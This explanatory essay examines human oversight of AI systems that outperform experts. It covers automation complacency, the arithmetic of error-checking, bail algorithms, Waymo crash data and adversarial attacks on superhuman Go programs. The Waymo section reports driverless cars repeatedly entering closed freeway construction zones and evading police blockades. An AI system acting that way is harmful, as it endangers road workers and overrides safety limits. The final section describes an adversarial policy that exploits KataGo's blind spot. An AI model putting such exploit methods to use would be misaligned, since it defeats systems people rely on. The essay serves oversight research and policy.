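# Human oversight of AI systems that outperform experts, and the division of tasks between people and machines

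## What human oversight is, and why reliable machines weaken it

Hospitals use AI to read scans, insurers use it to approve claims, and software firms use it to write much of their code. Many of them also assign people to supervise it, which is called human oversight. For example, a radiologist checks a scan the software has marked, a caseworker approves a risk score, and a programmer reviews a code change before it goes live. Laws, company policies and ethical codes now require or recommend this oversight, and catching errors is only one of the reasons.

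Since before machine learning, engineers have assumed that a person watching an automatic system will notice when it goes wrong and correct it. Psychologists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have doubted this since at least the early 1980s, and their doubt grows as the machine improves. The problem is pressing now that some AI systems make fewer errors than the experts who check them.

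### Checking cases and governing systems

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because the activity must be deliberate, somebody has to hold the role, with training and a place in the organisation, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake does not count. The overseer monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or less severe.

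That definition covers two different activities, case-level checks and system-level oversight. Suppose a hospital uses a tool that gives each head CT scan a probability score for bleeding. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool about one patient and corrects the report before anyone acts on it is making a case-level check. A designer who studies results over many patients, finds that the tool's accuracy has drifted and retrains it is doing system-level oversight, as is a compliance officer who orders the retraining. Gaube and colleagues put the designer and the officer in separate layers, but neither checks individual reports before they take effect. System-level oversight also includes the decision whether to buy the tool and the power to switch it off. Most of the psychological evidence in this section concerns people who watch a machine work in real time, so it applies far more to case-level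 checks than to system-level oversight.

Case-level checking works differently depending on whether the machine waits for the person's approval. A bank clerk who must approve each transfer can veto any of them, while someone who watches transfers go through on a screen, with a button to halt them, has to notice a problem first. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. In common usage, a human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human in command decides whether and when to use the system.

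People who are asked to approve a machine's actions can end up merely watching it work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this happening with AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps on their own and pause to ask the user's permission. As the requests keep coming, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a habit known as "approval fatigue", even though they still formally authorise every step.

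*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. The person needs causal power, meaning a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button does not give. The person also needs enough knowledge of the situation to see which action would avert the harm, enough self-control to carry it out, and the intention to do so. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. The paper gives the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A reliable machine weakens the overseer's knowledge and attention, which are harder for an employer to supply than a working stop button.

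### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. It discusses chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they try to eliminate the operator by automating every task they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the two hardest, which are monitoring whether the automatic system is working properly and taking over when it is not.

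Bainbridge argues that when automation takes over the routine work, operators lose practice and their sense of what the process is doing. Someone who runs a plant by hand practises the controls all day, learns how the process behaves, and keeps track of its current state. Learning the current state takes time, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When something breaks in an automated plant, the operator has to take over without this preparation, while the process is misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that automating a process leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who has been doing the work all along.

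She also made two observations that remain relevant. The people who monitored the automated plants of her day were mostly former manual operators, so the plants relied on skills that the next generation would never acquire. And the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Baxter and colleagues returned to her paper in *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012) and found the same ironies, but they relied on published or reported cases and could not establish how widespread these problems were.

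### Four difficulties for the monitor

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, applied Bainbridge's analysis to machine learning and distinguished four difficulties in it: capacity, attention, attitude and currency. They call these together "the control problem". In other writing about AI, that phrase usually means the problem of keeping a machine far more intelligent than people under human command, so it is safer to name the individual difficulties.

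Capacity depends on what a human mind can follow. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) point out in *Flying by the seat of their pants* that a person needs about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple light or sound. The fastest trades when they wrote took around 10 microseconds, so 15,000 or more could happen before a trader reacted to a signal. The trader can therefore follow the market only in summary and after a delay.

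On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital went live with wrongly installed code. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The speed of the orders explains only part of the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error. Staff had enough time to respond, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, nothing required anyone to check them, and the firm did not act on them that day.

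People can also lack the capacity to oversee a machine that works slowly. Bainbridge asked on what grounds a human monitor can reject a computer's decision if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. She called the monitor's task "impossible". That is nearly right when the monitor can check a judgement only by making it again, less well than the computer did, but too strong when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a completed crossword.

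Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance studies that go back to 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of a partly automated car that steers and controls its own speed. The driver's hands and feet are free, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. They quote the human factors researcher Neville Stanton, who compared the experience to watching paint dry.

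The obvious remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. An alarm can monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. A supervisor can make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge reported that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Air traffic control does better by limiting how long a controller spends at the display. Baxter and Cartlidge considered the same rule for trading floors and saw that it would not be enough, because even a rested person is far too slow.

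Attitude is whether the monitor still believes that watching is worth the effort. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, including one's own senses. This bias causes errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where the person does something wrong because the machine recommended it. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026), professional pilots made both kinds of error in flight simulators. Error rates reached around 55% in scenarios where the pilots could have checked information that would have exposed the mistake.

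Researchers disagree about how far attitude is separate from attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental work and gave attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. Zerilli and colleagues accept this finding but argue that people attend to the other tasks only because they already trust the machine to be left alone, and that the effect disappears when the machine is visibly unreliable. This seems the better reading, and it makes the monitor look less lazy than the word "complacency" suggests. If someone has three jobs and one has needed no attention for months, spending the time on the other two is sensible on almost every day, but it fails when a fault occurs.

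Loss of currency, meaning that a skill is no longer kept in practice, is the slowest of the four to show. When experienced process operators move a plant from one setting to another, they make as few adjustments as they can, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge, like manual skill, fades when it isn't used. Researchers have begun to measure such losses among professionals who work with AI.

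These difficulties reinforce one another. A person who cannot follow how a system reaches its outputs has little basis for questioning them, and even less after they stop practising the task themselves, so they trust the outputs more readily.

### The better the machine, the worse the monitor

Decades of research on aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control indicate that people detect fewer of a machine's failures as the machine becomes more reliable. Zerilli and colleagues cite experiments by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) in which people were generally better at detecting automation failures when the automation was less reliable.

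A person monitoring a reliable system may see very few errors. In a hypothetical example, a checker reads fifty cases a day. If the system errs once in ten cases, the checker sees about five errors a day. If it errs once in a thousand, the checker sees about one error every four working weeks. The checker also reads 999 correct outputs for each error, and each one makes checking seem a little more like wasted effort.

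Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Adding a second person does not help much either, since they found the bias in teams as well as individuals, and two people who share a monitoring task may each leave some of the effort to the other.

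Automation bias and complacency resist training, but some measures may still reduce them. In a study by Skitka and colleagues (2000), people showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey warned against treating that result as conclusive. They also thought that training people to divide their attention might reduce complacency, but nine years later Zerilli and colleagues knew of no research that had confirmed this.

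Much of this evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, but Zerilli and colleagues saw no reason to expect a machine-learning system that sorts benefit claims to induce less complacency. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse because they produce plans, actions and text faster than a user can meaningfully review them. They report that experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Theirs is a position paper that relies in places on users' self-reports. Experiments in which people check AI outputs with known errors are a more direct test.

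If the regularity does carry over, an organisation that replaces a mediocre system with an excellent one will also make the person who monitors it less effective. This may matter less than before, because a system that errs more rarely than the expert leaves the expert little to catch, so inattention does little harm. Or the arrangement itself may be wrong, because it gives a person a job that people are bad at, and the organisation should find that person something else to do.

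## The argument that superhuman performance makes failed monitoring harmless

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) doubt that anything can keep people alert while they watch a machine that is usually right. But they argue that as a system nears a very high threshold of reliability, the dangers of complacency "diminish practically to zero", even though the people in charge of it are as complacent as ever.

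Their figure plots the level of complacency, and how dangerous it is, against a system's reliability. Both are low when the system is poor, because people watch it closely. Both rise as it improves, and the danger is greatest when the system works well almost all the time but still needs someone to step in. A dashed line marks "near perfect (better-than-human) reliability", beyond which complacency remains but the danger drops away. The curves are illustrative and not based on data, and the paper gives no number for the threshold.

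Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes much the same pattern using the example of a robotic car. If the car decides correctly 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day, which keeps them alert and in practice. A car that is always right needs no attention. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in about one day in a hundred. Watching feels pointless long before then, the driver's skills fade, and after a couple of months the car crashes.

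Zerilli and colleagues conclude from this that, outside special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly better than humans in the relevant domain or subdomain, meaning a part of the task where performance can be measured separately. If a tool falls below this threshold, they would rather divide the task, or use a tool so visibly weak that nobody trusts it, than rely on a bored monitor. They label a car that steers itself while the driver watches the road "Danger!" They are permissive about tools above the threshold, and recommend having no human in the loop for software that predicts the outcome of court cases. Waiting for a system to reach the threshold also does harm, most seriously in medicine and other work where people die because of delays.

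### What the argument assumes

The paper does not set the argument out in steps, but it needs three premises:

1. The system outperforms experts on the cases it will meet.
2. A check by a weaker expert adds little or does harm.
3. Oversight exists to catch errors.

Premise 1 is about future cases, so a good score on a test set supports it only if the test resembles the actual work. Premise 2 has some support from people who favour oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, and they count reducing those risks as part of the most demanding form of oversight. But premise 2 holds only if the expert is weak at checking answers, and checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, as with the completed crossword.

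Premise 3 is the easiest to miss. Under the EU's AI Act, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Langer, Lazar and Baum). The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective when it prevents harm, but also when it promotes fairness and makes decisions more accountable. A system with a low error rate might still fall short of some of these aims. Zerilli and colleagues themselves assume that it is always desirable for humans to have effective control, meaning that operators can correct or abort a system in time to avert the worst. Their argument is therefore most plausible as a case against checking individual outputs, and it gives no reason to remove the people who can switch the system off.

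Even if all three premises hold, the argument could support three conclusions of different strength. The weakest is that lapses are tolerable, so an employer can keep the monitor and need not worry much when the monitor's attention lapses. A stronger conclusion is that checking adds nothing, so the employer can drop it and save the money. The strongest is that checking does harm, so the employer should forbid it.

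All three claims appear in the 2019 paper, and a reader can accept the first without accepting the others. Zerilli and colleagues write that if machines pull further ahead of professionals, it will presumably "not much matter" whether people follow them perfunctorily, so lapses are tolerable. Their recommendation of no human in the loop goes further, since it treats the human check as dispensable. Where a task has been divided, they want the person "effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs", partly because human interference tends to introduce errors.

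### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a system's outputs are wrong at rate *e*. A checker corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs, called the catch rate, and changes a share *f* of the right outputs to wrong ones, called the false override rate. Afterwards two groups of errors remain: the wrong outputs that the checker missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and the right outputs that the checker spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after checking is their sum:

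*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without the check, the error rate would have been *e*. So checking lowers it only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

In words, the checker must correct more errors than they introduce. The table applies the formula to invented checkers who each see 10,000 cases.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | AI errors left | Errors added | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
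| 10% | 40% | 2% | 600 | 180 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 80 | 198 | 2.78% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 60 | 198 | 2.58% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 0 | 198 | 1.98% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 1% |

Over 10,000 cases, the checker removes 400 of the weaker system's errors and adds 180, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.8%. With the better system, a less attentive checker removes 20 errors and adds 198, so the error rate rises from 1% to 2.78%.

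Complacency explains very little of that reversal. Restoring the catch rate to 40% brings the final error rate down only to 2.58%. Even a checker who catches every error nearly doubles the system's error rate, because spoiling 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs adds 198 errors, while there were only 100 to remove. At a 1% error rate, the person in the last row, who approves everything without looking, performs best.

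Even a checker who catches every error helps only if *f* is smaller than *e*/(1 − *e*), which for a good system is almost the same as *e*. The checker must spoil correct outputs less often than the machine produces wrong ones, which gets harder as the machine improves.

An expert who checks a more accurate machine by redoing its work, and overrides it whenever they disagree, makes the results worse. The final answer is always the expert's, so if the expert errs in 10% of cases and the machine in 1%, the error rate rises from 1% to 10%. A checker who can verify the machine's answer directly, for instance by finding the clause that a contract summary cites, might almost never override a correct answer.

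### Why the two rates move together

One person's judgement produces both the catch rate and the false override rate, which the formula treats as separate quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish signal from noise when the evidence is uncertain. In this analysis, a checker has some ability to tell bad outputs from good ones and a threshold of suspicion at which they intervene. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. Raising it does the reverse, and a checker with an infinitely high threshold approves everything.

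A checker who knew exactly how good the machine was could avoid doing worse than it by approving everything. Checking therefore does harm only when people override the machine too readily given its quality. Whether they do cannot be determined from the arithmetic, because it depends on how people behave.

Some people clearly do overturn correct answers from a model that outperforms them. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection study in which people saw the predictions of a model that was right about 90% of the time. Their final judgements were right 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying the model. Even if they caught none of its errors, they must have overturned about 15% of its correct judgements, and if they caught some, they overturned more. The result may not carry over to a radiologist looking at a scan, because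 lie detection gives a person little to check the model's answer against.

A high rate of catching AI errors can also be misleading. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets on which the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, people received the AI's answer as advice. In the other, a person and the AI decided independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, people receiving advice rejected its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for tiebreakers. The tiebreaker arrangement was still more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right and people who already had an opinion seldom gave it up in those cases.

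### Whether the catch rate has to fall

In the second row of the table, the AI's error rate is lower but the catch rate is also halved, because people tend to monitor reliable machines less well. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found the same in a flight simulation, where people's monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. Reliability may not be the whole cause, however, because consistent performance may reduce attention even when it is poor. In two earlier experiments with 40 people, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* found that operators detected failures much less well when the automation's reliability stayed constant, whether low or high, than when it alternated every ten minutes.

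*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so they are especially likely to overlook the few errors an accurate system makes.

An employer could pay workers to stay attentive, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, have shown that this gets more expensive as the AI improves. A worker who expects to find nothing has little reason to look, so the rarer the AI's errors, the more the employer must pay to make looking worthwhile. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the result for managers. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows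 at least as fast as 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, so a tenfold fall in the error rate raises that minimum tenfold. More elaborate payment schemes can slow the growth, but the cost still has no upper limit as errors approach zero.

Their remedy is for the employer to plant some wrong outputs whose correct answers are already known, and to pay the checker a bonus for each one corrected. The checker's effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants and no longer on the AI's own error rate. Zerilli and colleagues had already called such "catch trials" promising, but observed that they work by secretly making a reliable system less reliable. They also worried that caseworkers might start to dismiss odd-looking cases as probably not real.

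So the catch rate need not collapse. But Yin and colleagues' model has the accuracy formula above with *f* set to zero, so their checker sometimes misses an error but never creates one, and checking cannot do harm. In practice, a bonus for correcting errors gives people a reason to override more, which could raise the false override rate that caused most of the lost accuracy in the table.

### Unequal errors and the price of a check

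Counting errors treats a missed brain haemorrhage and an unnecessary follow-up scan as equally bad. To weigh them, let *A* be the cost of an AI error that goes uncorrected, *B* the cost of an error that the checker introduces, and *k* the cost of carrying out one check. Checking is then worth it if

*ecA* > (1 − *e*)*fB* + *k*

Suppose a tool that reads head scans errs in 1% of cases, almost always by missing a bleed. A radiologist who checks it catches 20% of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct readings, almost always by ordering a needless second scan. In 10,000 scans, the radiologist finds 20 missed bleeds and orders 198 needless scans. Checking nearly triples the number of errors but may still be worthwhile, because before labour costs it breaks even if a missed bleed is about ten times as bad as a needless scan. Most people would put the ratio far higher. If the radiologist's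 typical mistake is instead to dismiss a bleed that the tool correctly flagged, the raw error count understates the case against checking.

The cost of labour can reverse the answer again. If a missed bleed were 20 times as bad as a needless scan, and a needless scan cost $300, the check would be worth about $6 per case, which pays for very little of a radiologist's time.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out when checking a draft saves more time than it takes. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if it slips through. Finding it therefore saves 590 minutes. If the draft contains an error, the first minute of checking has a one-in-five chance of finding it, so that minute saves 118 minutes on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the draft contains an error is above 1 in 118,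 or about 0.85%. A sensible worker stops checking when drafts are wrong less often than that.

Lijo's result supports the claim that checking eventually stops being worth the time, but only if the worker knows that the error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident of that, they would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Underestimating the rate also wastes more time than overestimating it. If the true rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who believes it is ten times lower loses about 33 minutes per task once the missed errors are counted, while one who believes it is ten times higher loses about seven. Lijo concludes that it is better to err towards suspicion. But his model, like the one that Yin and colleagues use, leaves out false overrides, and a suspicious checker who spoils good work would lose more than seven minutes.

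### Better than human and near-perfect

Zerilli and colleagues tend to treat two standards as one. They label the threshold in their figure "near perfect (better-than-human)" and use the same description in their advice on when to deploy a system. A system is better than human if it makes fewer or less serious errors than a proficient expert on the same cases. It is near-perfect if it makes so few errors that a monitor would have almost nothing to catch. The claim that complacency becomes harmless depends on near-perfect performance, but most of their evidence concerns better-than-human performance.

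Their most impressive example is a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, nearly half of whom had clerked for the justices. The program was still wrong in one case out of four. They also mention software that predicts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, and a system that detects early Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with just over 80%. In a footnote they concede that such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common the condition is, but reply that this doesn't matter so long as the machines do better than people. Better performance is a fair reason to trust the machine over the expert, but it does not show that a monitor would find nothing to correct.

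The same ambiguity may explain why they classify medical tools in two seemingly conflicting ways. They describe diagnostic software as approaching the better-than-human standard, but also give medical diagnostic tools as an example of "patently suboptimal" systems that call for caution. Both descriptions can be true of a tool that makes many errors on a task where doctors make even more.

A system can also be nearly perfect by percentage and still perform worse than people. Arbital's car is right 99.99% of the time but would crash within months if left alone, whereas ordinary drivers go years without a serious crash. Whether an accuracy rate is good depends on how many decisions it covers and how well people already do. A rise in the number of decisions can also outweigh a lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate with better screening,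 while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. The agency then approves 50% more harmful products than before.

In a plainer example, experts err in 10% of cases and a system errs in 8%. If the system's monitor falls asleep, patients are still better off than they were with the expert alone, so by that comparison the lapse is tolerable. But a checker with the 40% catch rate and 2% false override rate from the first row of the table would have cut the error rate from 8% to about 6.6%. Without that checking, a hospital network that reads 100,000 scans a year would make about 1,360 more errors, so the lapse is not harmless.

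If the system improves until it errs in 4% of cases and the checker stays the same, checking raises the error rate to about 4.3%, even though the system is still far from perfect. This checker breaks even when the system's error rate is about 4.8%. Both versions of the system outperform humans, but checking reduces errors only in the earlier one.

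## What it takes to show that a system is better than experts

The claim that a system outperforms experts can be true on average across the cases it will handle but false for some types of case. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 head scans a year, and 500 of them come from patients who have had brain surgery, which changes how a scan looks. The typical radiologist misreads 5% of the 9,500 ordinary scans and the software 2%. On the post-surgery scans, the radiologist misreads 8% and the software 20%. Over the year the software would make 290 errors and the radiologist 515, even though the software would be wrong two and a half times as often on scans of patients who have had brain surgery.

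The hospital's best radiologist might err in 2.5% of all cases, compared with 2.9% for the software, so the software would outperform most of the department but not her. The software and the radiologists may also make different kinds of errors. If radiologists mostly miss faint bleeds, while the software occasionally misses a large one that a medical student would see, the software could cause the worst outcome of the year despite making fewer errors.

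A system can be better than experts on average, in every subdomain or in the worst cases, or it can be better than the best expert. Evidence for one of these does little to establish the others, and which one matters depends on the decision. A hospital that must choose between software for every scan and radiologists for every scan only needs to know which is better on average. If it wants to forbid its best radiologist from overruling the software on a post-surgery scan, it needs evidence that the software is better than that radiologist on such scans. Even the average advantage is often small. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *The use of algorithms in society* (2024), quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, that in the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formulas were right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%.

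### Most judges and the best judges

Sunstein also reports that algorithms outperform 90% of judges in bail decisions (whether to release a defendant before trial), but that the top 10% of judges outperform the algorithms.

The finding comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges see a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain, and they can override it. The researchers measured misconduct, meaning that a released defendant failed to appear in court or was arrested for a new crime. A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants.

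That comparison is incomplete because nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use misconduct rates across judges to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance in choosing their overrides. But one judge in ten did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

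Sunstein's summary doesn't mention that all these judges had the algorithm's recommendation when they decided. The study compares the algorithm alone with judges who have its advice and sometimes reject it, so it does not show that a tenth of judges would beat the algorithm without that advice. For human oversight, this comparison is more useful than one with unaided judges, because a person who checks a machine's decisions case by case also has its answer and can change it.

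The good and weak judges used the recorded facts of a case in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weak ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Weak judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

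A court could not easily pick out the good judges in advance, because they resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The court would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out over many cases. If it cannot, the finding favours following the algorithm, because the average override does harm. If it can, barring every judge from overriding would lose the contribution of the best ones.

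### Waymo on city streets

Driving provides a much larger record than most expert work. Through June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from average human drivers over that distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The company takes its human benchmark from police records for the areas it serves, and it excludes freeways.

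A company's account of its own safety should be checked by outsiders, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has done this. Self-driving companies reported almost every crash to the federal government, however minor, while ordinary drivers leave many unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They found that 22% met this test. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, again excluding freeways (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower).

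The two analyses agree that the cars crash much less than people do overall. They agree less about where.

| City | All reportable crashes (institute) | Waymo crashes behind that figure | Injury crashes (institute) | Injury crashes (company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 31 | 82% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 25 | 76% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 6 | 78% fewer | 65% fewer |
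| Austin | 3% more | 2 | none recorded | 84% fewer |

The Austin data provide almost no evidence about whether the cars are better than human drivers. The cars had two crashes in about 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9. San Francisco is more puzzling because, for injury crashes, it is Waymo's best large city by the company's analysis and its worst by the institute's.

Part of the explanation is that the institute counted only five injury crashes there. The analyses also compare Waymo's cars with very different groups of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues include the whole urban area around San Francisco, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Denser neighbourhoods tend to have more crashes. Waymo also adjusts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people don't report.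 The human rate for San Francisco is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the institute's study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must have other causes, probably mainly the choice of streets. Such choices don't remove an overall advantage this large, but they may change how the subdomains rank.

Both analyses compare Waymo with the average driver, not an expert. Teoh and colleagues point out that this average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and they distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive. Waymo has tested its collision avoidance against a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger, but says that nobody has the mileage data to work out a crash rate for such drivers. A 95% reduction is large enough that the cars may well beat careful drivers too,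 but the published crash rates do not establish this.

The worst cases are harder still to measure because they are rare. Human drivers in the institute's study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. A fleet would need to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human rate.

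### The freeway restriction

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, and in June 2026 the company recalled thousands of them, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents, in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused its freeway trips, made changes and gradually resumed the trips from late July.

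On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also kept running on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

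The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

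The safety record and the DMV's finding can both be correct because they concern different roads and different events. The crash comparisons cover surface streets. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, had objected to the institute's study in July that counting crashes misses unsafe driving that doesn't end in one (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). His criticism fits the construction zones well, because a car that drives through a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash count. The workers inside may have been lucky, and a regulator who waits for the count to rise would act only after someone is hurt.

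Including the freeway miles might barely change the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past a closed construction zone, and a Waymo car on those miles is 100 times as likely to cause serious injury as an average human driver on an average mile. Adding those crashes to the company's record would lower its overall advantage from 95% to about 94%. The fleet would still prevent many more injuries than it caused, but sending it past road crews would be indefensible.

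Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes. When one human driver misreads a closure sign, the next will probably read it correctly, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure. A shared fault can put a whole fleet at risk at once. A company can correct the whole fleet just as quickly, but Waymo's correction over the summer did not solve the problem.

The DMV's order established that Waymo's good evidence for surface streets did not carry over to construction zones on freeways. It did not prove that people do better at freeway closures, since human drivers also end up in work zones and the department's statement gave no rate for them. Zerilli and colleagues ask for superiority in the relevant "domain or subdomain", and the regulator in effect applied the stricter subdomain test by restricting the cars only where the evidence was bad.

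### Superhuman Go programs that lose to an amateur

A system that is far better than experts on average may still fail when someone looks for its weak points. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

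Go players capture stones by surrounding them completely. The adversary won by inducing KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo kept playing as though the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

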